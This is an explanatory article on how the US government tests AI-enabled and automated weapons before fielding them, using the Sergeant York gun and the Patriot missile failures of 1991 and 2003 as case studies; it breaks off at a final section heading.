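# Government acceptance testing for AI systems before operational fielding

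## How a government decides that a system may enter service

Acceptance testing is the testing that a buyer conducts or commissions before agreeing to take or use a product. A failure in a government's missile battery, hospital record system or program that picks out targets can kill people, so officials want evidence before anyone depends on such a system. An acceptance criterion is a written requirement that the system show a particular result, under specified conditions and with a specified level of confidence, before it may enter use. Fielding means giving the system to the people who will use it in real operations.

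Governments developed much of their acceptance testing practice on weapons, and the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) has an unusually public record of it. Congress wrote parts of the testing process into law, and its auditors publish their findings. The department now also buys AI-enabled systems, in which a learned model performs part of the task together with other software, hardware and human users. A learned model is software whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

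### Three decisions

When an official announces that the government has "accepted" or "approved" a system, the word can refer to any of three decisions.

Accepting delivery is a contractual step in which an inspector compares the delivered item with the contract's description and signs if the two match, even if the contract describes the wrong thing. Once the inspector signs, the government owns the item and owes the price.

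Approving production means deciding how many more to buy. The government usually buys a weapon in limited numbers first, a stage that American law calls low-rate initial production, before buying it in quantity during full-rate production.

Approving a system for use means deciding that soldiers, doctors or analysts may rely on it in real operations. A careful approval includes conditions of use, which list the places, tasks, users and threats for which testers have tried the system and officials have approved it.

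The order of the three varies. Testers need actual units to test, and the Defense Department has traditionally run its first full operational tests on units from limited production, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The government has therefore already taken delivery of some units by the time those tests begin. In an emergency, troops may use a system years before anyone decides on full-rate production. A headline about "acceptance" may mean only that the government approved a delivery for payment.

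### Developmental and operational testing

During design, contractors and government engineers run developmental tests to check whether a system meets its technical specification. In operational testing, ordinary users work with the system in realistic conditions to check whether it helps them do the mission. The government runs these tests itself, mainly through test organizations in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) oversees operational tests and reports on them to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

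A made-up example shows why an army needs both. Suppose it orders a target detector with a camera and a learned model that draws boxes around military vehicles on a screen. The specification requires the detector to find 95 percent of vehicles at two kilometers in clear daylight. Engineers test it on 1,000 recorded scenes, each containing a vehicle, and it passes by finding 960.

Then a test team gives the detector to an ordinary crew in November rain, at the end of a twenty-hour shift. The rain reduces contrast, and the detector draws boxes around only 70 of every 100 vehicles. It also marks sheds and wet rocks every few minutes, so the tired crew starts to ignore it and acts on only 60 percent of the correct boxes. A crew that relies entirely on the detector would therefore catch 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 of the vehicles, or 42 in 100. If the same crew catches 50 in 100 with binoculars, the detector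 makes the crew worse at the job. The laboratory test accurately measured how the detector performs in clear daylight, but not how well a crew performs with it.

Testers sort such findings into three categories. Effectiveness is whether the system accomplishes its mission, and the figure of 42 vehicles in 100 belongs here. Suitability is whether its users can keep it working. A detector that only the manufacturer's engineer can recalibrate may be unsuitable even if it is accurate. Survivability is whether the system withstands attack. An enemy might dazzle the detector's camera, break into its computer, or paint netting in a pattern that causes the model to make errors.

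Concurrency means producing or fielding a system while its makers are still developing and testing it. If the factory builds five detectors a month and the operational test ends ten months after production starts, a flaw found at the end of the test is already in fifty detectors. The argument for taking that risk is that waiting delays delivery, which already takes years. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major weapon programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for 82 programs in 2019. Software flaws are easier to fix across many units, since sending a repair to fifty detectors costs little more than sending it to one, although somebody then has to test the repair.

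GAO attributes program delays more to managers' optimism about how a system will perform than to the problems found in testing, which managers often blame. Tests expose that optimism late and at high cost. GAO proposes involving testers from the start and testing repeatedly in small rounds. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that, historically, findings did not usually reach a program until the test report was signed.

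### What the operational test office can and cannot stop

Congress created the office in 1983 and set out its powers in title 10 of the United States Code, which covers the armed forces. Under section 139, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints a civilian Director with the Senate's consent. The President may dismiss the Director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can give views directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval, and has access to any department records the work requires.

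The Director must also send Congress an annual report that assesses any waivers of testing requirements, which are official decisions to let a system proceed without meeting a requirement. If the Director submits the report in restricted form, Congress must also get an unclassified version. This duty does not require the Director to publish the report, which came to matter in August 2026, when the Pentagon ended its public reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

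Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, comes closest to a gate. It applies to major defense acquisition programs, broadly the most expensive ones. Before an operational test begins, the Director must approve the test plan in writing, including its funding, and decides how many units the government will buy for the test. The contractor's employees may help conduct the test only in jobs they would also do in combat. A computer simulation or a study of design documents does not by itself count as an operational test.

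After the test, the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The Director sends the same report to the Secretary and the defense committees of Congress. Nobody in the department may make the final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the Director has submitted the report and the committees have received it.

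Full-rate production has to wait for the Director's report, whatever its conclusion. Even if the Director reports that a weapon is neither effective nor suitable, the Secretary can approve full-rate production the same day, provided that the committees have received the report. The U.S. Code still had this wording on November 12, 2026. The Director can block production only at the beginning, by withholding written approval of the test plan, because a major weapon program cannot move to full-rate production without an operational test, and the test cannot start without that approval.

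The review is also tied to full-rate production, so the department can put a system into operation before that decision without completing the review. Congress anticipated this and required the Director to report "as soon as practicable" after the decision to use the system, which is too late to affect that decision.

There is a decent argument against giving a tester a veto. The Director knows how a weapon performed in a test, but the Secretary also has to weigh what troops will carry if they don't get it, and a poor jammer may be better than none. However, the officials who make that judgment have often staked years and their reputations on the program, and GAO's findings about optimism give little reason to trust them unchecked. The American compromise leaves the decision with the Secretary but makes it harder to field a system without the test results being known. How well this works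 depends on how honest the report is and how willing Congress is to act on it.

Congress wrote a separate rule for survivability, section 4172 of the U.S. Code. A major vehicle, platform or conventional weapon with features that protect its users cannot go beyond low-rate production until testers have fired at it with the munitions it is likely to face in combat, while it carries its normal fuel and explosives. The Secretary can waive the test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must then explain how the department will judge survivability instead. A learned model on a server has no physical features that protect users, and section 4172 would apply to it only if the Secretary designated it.

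### The lighter routes, by which most AI arrives

The definition of "major" matters a great deal. Under section 4201 of the U.S. Code, *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, a program qualifies if the Secretary designates it as major or expects it to cost more than $1 billion in research, development and testing or more than $4.5 billion in procurement, in 2024 dollars. The cost thresholds do not apply to automated information systems. Congress also excluded entire acquisition pathways, the sets of procedures that the department follows for different kinds of purchase.

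The U.S. Code's *Middle Tier of Acquisition for Rapid Prototyping and Rapid Fielding* covers two kinds of program. A rapid prototyping program aims to field a usable prototype within five years of an approved requirement. A rapid fielding program uses proven technology and aims to start production within six months and finish fielding within five years. Both need a process for evaluating operational performance, but Congress did not specify who should evaluate it or what result would be good enough. Managers may seek expedited waivers of rules they think add delay and little value.

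The software pathway is faster still. The U.S. Code's *Software Acquisition Pathways* directs the department to consider how a program will show that its software is fit for operational use within a year of first committing money to it, and then deliver new capabilities at least annually. The department does not treat such software as a major program unless a senior acquisition official designates it as one. The statute also lists the role of operational testing among the things the Secretary is to "tailor".

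Section 139 allows the Director to designate a program as major for the purposes of plan approval and reporting, whatever it costs, so on the wording of the law a Director could ask for a test plan from quite a small AI project. The Director would have to choose to do this and have the staff to follow it through. Scanlon's *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office's oversight list in February 2026 included just 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raised the question of whether Congress needs to explicitly require some oversight of these programs.

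Congress has meanwhile loosened the testing requirements for new software. Section 218 of the December 2025 defense law (U.S. Code, note to section 4171) sets up an alternative test pathway. Programs on it are exempt from the initial operational test, and the Director may not demand a particular test plan or approve tests in advance. In return, the military services must write a single test strategy and a plan for collecting data. The Director gets unrestricted access to the raw results and evaluates them throughout the life of any program that the office oversees.

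War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, described access to this pathway as "not guaranteed". That fits programs the Secretary must designate individually, but the law's definition also covers, without designation, defense software acquisition programs that began on or after December 18, 2025.

The change makes sense for software that its makers revise every month. By the time the report on a single large test appears, the tested version may be gone, and a steady flow of data could catch a decline that a one-off test would miss. But the pathway has no point at which someone must approve or reject the system on the evidence. Congress asked for criteria for assessing mission effects and suitability, but set no result that a program must reach before people use its software.

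Commercial services fit the older law even less well. A department that pays for access to a model on a supplier's computers is not buying a production run, so a rule about moving from limited to full-rate production cannot stop the system from entering service. Unless the department requires its own test in the contract or the approval for use, it may have only the supplier's test results.

### Why learned models are harder to test

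Testers cannot try every input to ordinary software, since even a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. But they can read the code, see that it treats all negative numbers alike, for example, and try a few from each group. They cannot find such groups by reading a learned model, because its behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers set by training. A correct answer on one foggy photograph is only modest evidence about the next. Testers therefore have to sample from the conditions that users will meet and reason statistically, so the choice of conditions and the sample size are part of the acceptance criterion.

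Those conditions also change. A detector trained on summer photographs may do badly in snow, or after the enemy repaints its trucks, even though its code is the same. If the developer retrains it on photographs of the new conditions, the model changes too.

Each new version needs regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to see whether something that worked has broken. An average score can hide the damage. For example, a test set might contain 900 images of trucks and 100 of ambulances. The old version recognizes 855 trucks and 95 ambulances, 95 percent of each. The new one recognizes 882 trucks and 78 ambulances. An army that required only a better average would approve the update because the overall score rose from 95 to 96 percent, even though the number of ambulances missed rose from 5 to 22.

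The operational test office anticipated at least part of the problem. According to GAO, its April 2023 plan called for updated guidance on testing AI-enabled systems.

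## The Sergeant York gun and the creation of an independent test office

The Army approved production of the M247 Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in May 1982, before Congress created the operational test office in September 1983. The tests that ended the program took place in 1985, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted the office's verdict and canceled the gun that August. Later accounts often conflate the office's creation with the gun's cancellation. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, lists the gun's "embarrassing test failures" among the reasons for the 1983 law.

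The Sergeant York, also called DIVAD (Division Air Defense), consisted of two 40-millimeter guns, a computer and radar on a tank chassis. Its crew of three was to travel with the tanks at the front. The radar and computer would find aircraft, sort and rank them as targets, and aim the guns.

The Army wanted the Sergeant York gun to counter Soviet helicopters. A helicopter with antitank missiles can hover behind cover, rise just long enough to fire, and drop back out of sight. One Soviet missile in service by 1977 had a range of 5 kilometers, according to Phillips in *An Ineffective System*. The Army's existing Vulcan gun could reach only 1,200 meters, so a Soviet crew could destroy tanks from about four times the Vulcan's range.

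### A plan to save several years

The program began in February 1977, and the Army planned to have the gun in service by October 1983, about six and a half years later. Seven other large Army weapons had taken an average of nearly 12 years, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the main public account of the program.

Two companies, Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics, had 29 months to build competing prototypes with very little government supervision. The Army set 12 firm requirements and let the companies trade away any of 43 others to save money. Ford gave up night vision. After a "shootoff" between the prototypes, the winner would correct its prototype's faults while starting production.

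Army officials knew this was risky, so they made both companies use parts that already worked in other weapons. Ford's contract fixed the prices of the first three annual batches and required the company to correct design faults at its own expense. However, it tied each batch to a calendar date rather than a test result, so officials who waited for better evidence could lose a good price. GAO later concluded that officials gave those prices too much weight.

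The Army postponed much of the testing until after production had started, including tests of cold-weather performance and of durability in battlefield conditions. It also put off fully assessing whether soldiers could operate and maintain the gun, and how well it would protect a larger force in combat. Under the original schedule, the Army would have signed the contract for the remaining guns in October 1982, three months before the first test of production guns ended.

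### Tests from 1981 to 1984

Ford won the competition, although both prototypes had numerous faults. The Army ran a "check test" from November 1981 to January 1982 to see whether Ford had corrected its prototype's faults. Henry Connor of GAO testified to senators that it had not (Connor, 1984). Army and Pentagon officials still supported buying the first batch in May 1982, arguing that the gun met most performance requirements.

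Government testers had planned a seven-month test of reliability and durability. After three attempts to show that the prototype was ready for production, they judged it unsuitable for testing and stopped. The Army's project manager and Ford ran a smaller test themselves. In January 1983, GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* warned that the Army did not plan to have its own test agencies check reliability until production guns were available.

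Congress learned little of this from the data sheets the Pentagon sent. Connor described a test in which the gun was supposed to fire 15,000 rounds and travel 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds and, because subsystems kept failing, traveled less than 300 miles. In the data sheet, the Pentagon said only that there had been fewer events than planned.

Ford delivered the first production gun in March 1984. In the test that followed, it met 18 of 26 contract specifications by Ford's own assessment. The specifications it had not yet met included those for reaction time, classifying targets by radar, and hitting aircraft that flew without maneuvering. Connor did not give a figure for the reaction time, but a slow reaction is a serious fault in a weapon meant to hit helicopters that appear only briefly.

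That summer Weinberger ordered a short trial in conditions closer to combat. Over five days at Fort Bliss, Texas, three guns hit moving targets and could track and engage several aircraft even when testers jammed their radar. But jamming caused problems at longer distances, and the guns had trouble keeping up with M60 tanks. GAO considered the trial inconclusive because it was small and not very realistic. In September 1984 Weinberger withheld production money from the next budget until the Army had tested the gun properly.

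### The 1985 tests

A six-month developmental test, which ended in May 1985, compared production guns with the contract. They met 141 of 163 specifications. An operational test from April to June put guns and crews into simulated battles. GAO reported these results from the two tests:

| Measure | Required | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Average operating time between failures, power system that moves the guns | 260 hours | 36 hours |
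| Average operating time between failures, whole gun | 37 hours | 21 hours (estimate) |
| Share of time available for operations | 90 percent | 64 percent at best |
| Average repair time | 0.5 to 1 hour, depending on who does the repair | 2.01 hours |

The Army's test agency estimated that the 64 percent would fall to 33 percent if it counted supply and administrative delays. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, a gun that averages 21 hours between failures has a 32 percent chance (e^(−24/21)) of running for 24 hours without one. At the required average of 37 hours, the chance would be 52 percent, so even a gun that met the requirement would break down on about half of its days of continuous operation.

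The Army measured effectiveness by comparing a force's losses to air attack under the Sergeant York's protection with its losses under the Vulcan's. The new gun would pass if losses were 27 to 36 percent lower. For example, if a force protected by Vulcans lost 100 vehicles, it could lose 73 with the Sergeant York and still reach the bottom of that range. Because the criterion was relative, it set no limit on how many vehicles the force could lose.

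The test produced 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. Three Army bodies evaluated the results, and each was more favorable than the last.

The Army's Combat Developments Experimentation Center thought that 51 trials might be too few, especially as conditions varied so much. It gave more weight to the roughly 1,200 opportunities a Sergeant York had to engage an aircraft, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's Operational Test and Evaluation Agency went back to the trials, removed those in which it judged the aircraft no threat, and concluded that the gun had passed, though it acknowledged that the criterion had limitations. On August 22 the office of the Secretary of the Army found the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and left out that caveat.

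The Pentagon disputed GAO's account of this sequence. It described the center's report as an early "quick look" and said the Army had more and better data by August.

Neither way of counting was very reliable. Opportunities within one half-hour battle shared a crew, the weather and an attack plan, so the 1,200 opportunities were not independent tests. If there were 25 battles with 48 opportunities each, and results in the same battle had a modest correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 opportunities would carry about as much information as 1,200 / (1 + 47 × 0.1), or roughly 210, independent ones. Removing battles in which nobody was in danger is defensible, but it shrank an already small sample and made the result depend on the agency's judgment of what counted as a threat.

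The new operational test office studied the same data. It agreed that the Sergeant York improved on the Vulcan, but found that the gun did not adequately protect the force and spent too much time under repair. Helicopters hovered and fired from beyond the gun's range. The gun shot down too few of them, and the force suffered heavy losses.

The Army also accepted that the gun was ineffective against hovering helicopters, which it said had stayed farther away than the gun's designers had planned for. Its disagreement with the office was therefore over the standard, because the Army was comparing the gun with the Vulcan while the office was asking whether it protected the troops.

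Congress had set yet another standard, under which Weinberger could have further money only after certifying that the gun performed at least as well as its contract required, Time reported. A gun could have met all 163 specifications and still been useless against a helicopter outside its design range. Ford's warranty likewise covered the specifications but not performance in the operational test.

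### The cancellation and its cost

Weinberger canceled the program on August 27, 1985. The Army had planned to buy 614 guns for $4.04 billion, had ordered 146 and had received 64, by GAO's count. News reports, including the Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe*, put the number received at 65 and the money spent at $1.8 billion.

Five days earlier, senior Army officials had told Weinberger that an abrupt stop would be uneconomic. The Los Angeles Times (1986) suggested they might have been right, because canceling cost nearly as much as completing a large number of the guns. A Christian Science Monitor editorial estimated that canceling saved taxpayers $3 billion. Both could be true if most of the saving came from the 468 guns that the Army had not yet ordered. The government had to pay a lot to stop because it had ordered so many guns before learning how they performed.

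The Army still lacked an effective defense against Soviet helicopters. Over three decades it canceled four successive air defense systems of this kind, at a total cost of more than $6.7 billion, according to FAS's *M247 Sergeant York DIVAD*.

### How the Army's argument held up

The real threat from helicopters is the best argument for having hurried, but the gun failed against the tactic that made it urgent. If Phillips's date is right, the long-range Soviet missile was already in service when the program began, so the Army did not need to wait until 1985 to test the gun against helicopters firing from that distance.

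The Sergeant York's chassis, radar and guns came from mature designs, but making them work together was harder than the Army expected. Using proven components was weak evidence that the system would work, because tests of the separate parts could not show how they would behave together.

The Army used a similar plan successfully for its Multiple Launch Rocket System, which entered service in just over six years, only four months late. That launcher was much simpler, with no radar and no need to find targets or hit moving ones. The Army also scheduled an operational test of production launchers before approving full production. Concurrency can evidently work when the engineering is easy and a realistic test still comes before full production.

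The Sergeant York's plan saved less time than intended. By 1985 the Army expected the gun to enter service in March 1987, ten years after the program started. That was still faster than the 12-year average for the other weapons, but three and a half years behind schedule. A lack of test information caused part of the delay. Without it, officials could not justify their budget request for 1981, so they lost the first year's purchase and had to postpone production by 18 months. GAO found that the plan left few chances to solve technical problems before the Army committed to production, though it did not blame the plan for the problems themselves, which can arise in any complex weapon.

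### The latrine fan and other stories

In the best-known story about the Sergeant York, its radar mistakes a latrine's exhaust fan for an enemy aircraft. The story was circulating by two days after the cancellation, when the Christian Science Monitor's *Scrapping the York gun* joked that the gun had been more of a threat to latrines than to aircraft. GAO's 1986 audit and Connor's testimony describe the tests at length, but neither mentions a latrine. The story remains an anecdote, though not an absurd one, since spinning fan blades can produce a radar return something like a rotor's, and Connor did report a problem with how the tracking radar locked on.

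We Are The Mighty's *M247 tank attacked more toilets than jets* includes a story with even less support, in which the gun swings toward a stand full of visiting dignitaries and several are hurt scrambling away.

According to Defense Media Network, Representative Denny Smith of Oregon made the more serious charge that the Army had faked some results, including in tests where the target drones carried radar reflectors. Reflectors alone would not prove this, because testers legitimately use them to make a small drone look as large on radar as a real aircraft. The test becomes unfair only if the drone looks larger than that.

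### Why Congress wanted a separate office

In 1983 the Pentagon's test director worked for the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who was also responsible for developing the weapons. A congressional staffer compared the department to students who write and grade their own exams (Asman, 1983, *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*).

Senator William Roth, who helped write the law, made the case for independent testing at a hearing that June. In his statement, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), he said that contractors' skilled technicians were standing in for ordinary soldiers in some tests and that the test director had to request money through the Under Secretary. He was most worried about momentum, because contractors wanted to start production and officials had staked their reputations on the weapon. Roth saw benefits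 in moving quickly, provided that someone independent checked the results.

The Army, Navy and Air Force already had their own test organizations, but these could not stop service leaders from going ahead against their advice. In 1982 the Navy's testers recommended against approving the F/A-18 for service as an attack aircraft, partly because its range was too short, but the Navy recommended full production anyway. Conahan (1983), in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, gave senators this example and several others, including the Sergeant York. Army testers had found the gun susceptible to electronic noise, but the data sheet for Congress omitted the finding. The gun was thus part of the case for the law, along with the Patriot missile, the M1 tank and the Tomahawk.

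Congress therefore put the new Director outside both the military services and the Under Secretary's organization. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the office on July 14, 1983, according to Voteview. That margin probably overstates senators' enthusiasm for the office, since Aviation Week's *A Bad Idea for Testing* (1983) described Senate leaders' support as a compromise to pass the defense budget and save money for the MX missile.

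That year the Pentagon responded to GAO's criticism of its test equipment by saying that existing policies and procedures already dealt with the problems. Other opponents of the office feared more bureaucracy and even slower purchases. According to GAO's later account, a Pentagon advisory panel argued in 1993 that the office created unnecessary oversight, demanded too much detail, restricted the services' discretion over testing and kept contractors out of tests where the services needed them. GAO replied that these problems were perceived rather than documented. In 1995 a House committee recommended abolishing the office. Pryor (1995), in *Operational Test and Evaluation*, opposed the move in the Senate, and the office survived.

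The Sergeant York program is some evidence for the objection that testing causes delay, since the Pentagon named the extra operational testing as one reason the program fell behind. The battlefield tests cost $54 million, according to Time magazine, only a little over 1 percent of the program's planned $4.04 billion.

The new office's effect on the outcome is harder to judge. Early in 1984 the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose conflict of interest had worried Congress, told the Army not to buy a third batch without realistic tests. The Army's own experimentation center also found the gun ineffective. But the Army's official position in August 1985 was favorable, and the office gave Weinberger an evaluation that had not passed through the Army's leadership. Without it, Weinberger might still have canceled the gun, but he would have had to overrule the Army with no independent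 assessment.

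## Patriot missile batteries in 1991 and 2003: automation outside its tested conditions

The Army fielded the Patriot air defense system in January 1984. The Patriot fires guided missiles at aircraft, and upgrades that began in 1988 let it target short-range ballistic missiles too. A battery has a radar, eight launchers and a control station where a small crew watches a computer classify whatever the radar detects. The computer can also run most of an engagement itself.

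Patriot batteries failed in opposite ways in two wars against Iraq. In February 1991 a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not engage a Scud ballistic missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In March and April 2003 batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew, after the software reported enemy missiles. In both wars the Army used the system in conditions that its designers had not planned for or its testers had not tried.

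### The clock at Dhahran

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the 1991 failure to how the battery's computer kept time. When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where it should appear next and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and on the time, so an error in the time moves the gate.

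The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, reaching 36,000 after an hour. The computer converted this count to seconds, in effect multiplying it by 0.1. Computers store fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and no finite sum of these equals a tenth, just as no finite decimal equals a third. In binary, a tenth is 0.0001100110011..., with the pattern repeating forever. The Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, held numbers in 24 bits and dropped any further digits.

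GAO's figures match 0.1 cut off after 23 binary digits, which would leave one bit for the sign. The stored value would then be 838,860/8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046, so the computer would lose about 0.000000095 seconds on every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million times, so the error grows to about 0.34 seconds.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (meters) |
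|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last column implies a missile speed of about 2,000 meters per second. At the Scud speed that GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 meters. Either shift is far too large for a Patriot to track a Scud. Army officials told GAO that tracking became impossible once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

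### Why the fault seemed harmless

The Patriot's designers expected it to fight in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour. They expected crews to move often to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours in one place. After four hours, the clock error is about 0.014 seconds, and a target flying at 1,500 miles per hour travels 9 meters in that time. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in place to guard airfields and ports, the targets flew two and a half times as fast, and some crews left the computer on for days.

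On February 11, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Israeli crews had collected the data with recorders attached to their Patriots. American commanders had declined to use recorders because they feared shutting the system down. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50 percent after 20 hours. GAO found that officials never used the data to work out this limit because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for that long.

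Army officials corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the radar's range gate, but didn't say how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the Scud hit.

Arranging wartime transport took time, and each software change required shutting a battery down for an hour or two. But the project office could have messaged crews to restart their systems every eight hours. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, blames the failure on the distance between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. A test with a crew running a battery for several days would probably have exposed the problem, and the Army conducted an endurance test after the war.

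### How crews came to use automatic mode

In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the contractor adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is much more for the software to confuse with a missile. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, took part in early studies that found automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army told crews in its first guidance not to use it.

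Ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to carry out each step of an engagement, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. The Army came out of the war confident in that mode. The Patriot project manager claimed success against 70 percent of the Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind the claim did not support it. Hawley says the Army then cut operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews.

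### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

The British board of inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover many models from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered a radio query with a friendly code, had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded one of the two sets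 of codes for querying aircraft. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The board also criticized the training, which had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system but had not focused on recognizing false alarms. It estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide and concluded that, if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, which would have left the crew little choice but to accept or reject the label, without the time to question a neighboring unit that a minute allows. The British board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its estimate is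 probably better, though the two figures may cover different parts of the engagement.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders put launchers on standby so that crews could check again before firing. On April 2, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley writes that the officer coordinating several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile where the computer had sent the interceptor, and its seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings.

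Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto the aircraft. The attack injured nobody.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Defense Secretary, reviewed all three incidents. It found that the encrypted identification system performed "very poorly" and that air defense units could not reliably share what they saw. It also thought that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack much better than the war the batteries fought. The Board recommended giving operators more control and supporting them with new software, displays and training.

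### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

In 30 days of war, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Board put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. When real targets are this rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that the software judges each flight once and recognizes all nine real missiles. The number of false alarms then depends only on how often it mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile:

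| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |

Software that classified 99.9 percent of friendly flights correctly would still be wrong in 41 of its 50 alarms. For even half of its alarms to be correct, it could misclassify at most about one friendly flight in 4,600.

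The last row matches the number of aircraft shot down. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that American batteries engaged 11 targets, two of which (18 percent) were friendly aircraft. If testers had flown 500 friendly aircraft past a battery with an error rate of 1 in 20,500, they would have had a 98 percent chance of seeing no mistaken engagement.

This calculation is simplified. There were about 60 batteries, many flights probably passed several of them, and the Board thought that possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so the error rate per sighting was lower than the rate per flight. Both errors also arose in specific conditions. One involved an aircraft descending toward a radar with its identification equipment not working, and the other followed interference between radars. A few dozen test flights in those conditions could reveal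 more than thousands of ordinary ones.

The odds also differed by type of target. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and the only target that American batteries engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. Such missiles usually come from aircraft, and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to doubt that the target on its screen was an anti-radiation missile.

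### What earlier tests had found

A series of operational tests before the war had shown that the Patriot's engagement software could misclassify targets, according to Hawley's review of some 20 years of test reports and assessments. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and the Army did not add it to operator training or procedures. The tests had even identified the specific risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, according to the defense analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding cites. The public accounts do not include how often this happened in tests.

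Earlier tests had also revealed problems with identifying aircraft. According to an Army document quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews in earlier exercises and tests had positively identified too few aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of the operational test office, told the magazine that joint tests had found communications problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had permanently fixed such a well-known weakness.

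The Arizona Daily Star reported that White's family later sued Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, alleging that the company had known about frequent misidentification. Even without that allegation, the Army's own test record shows that the problem was not new.

The Army relied on operators to catch the software's mistakes, but according to Hawley, nobody tested whether they could. Evaluators noticed human errors but often dismissed them as isolated training problems to fix later, and most went unfixed. Hawley also criticizes the Army's own human-factors specialists, who kept assessing screens and controls as if crews still operated the system by hand, even as the job became supervising a computer.

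The last operational test before the war was also limited to one battery at a time, because testers had only one simulator of the kind they needed, according to the operational test office's 2004 entry on the system, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*. A test of one battery could not reproduce the false tracks that could arise when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. The office called for tests of whole battalions and for exercises with many types of aircraft.

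### How far crews relied on the software

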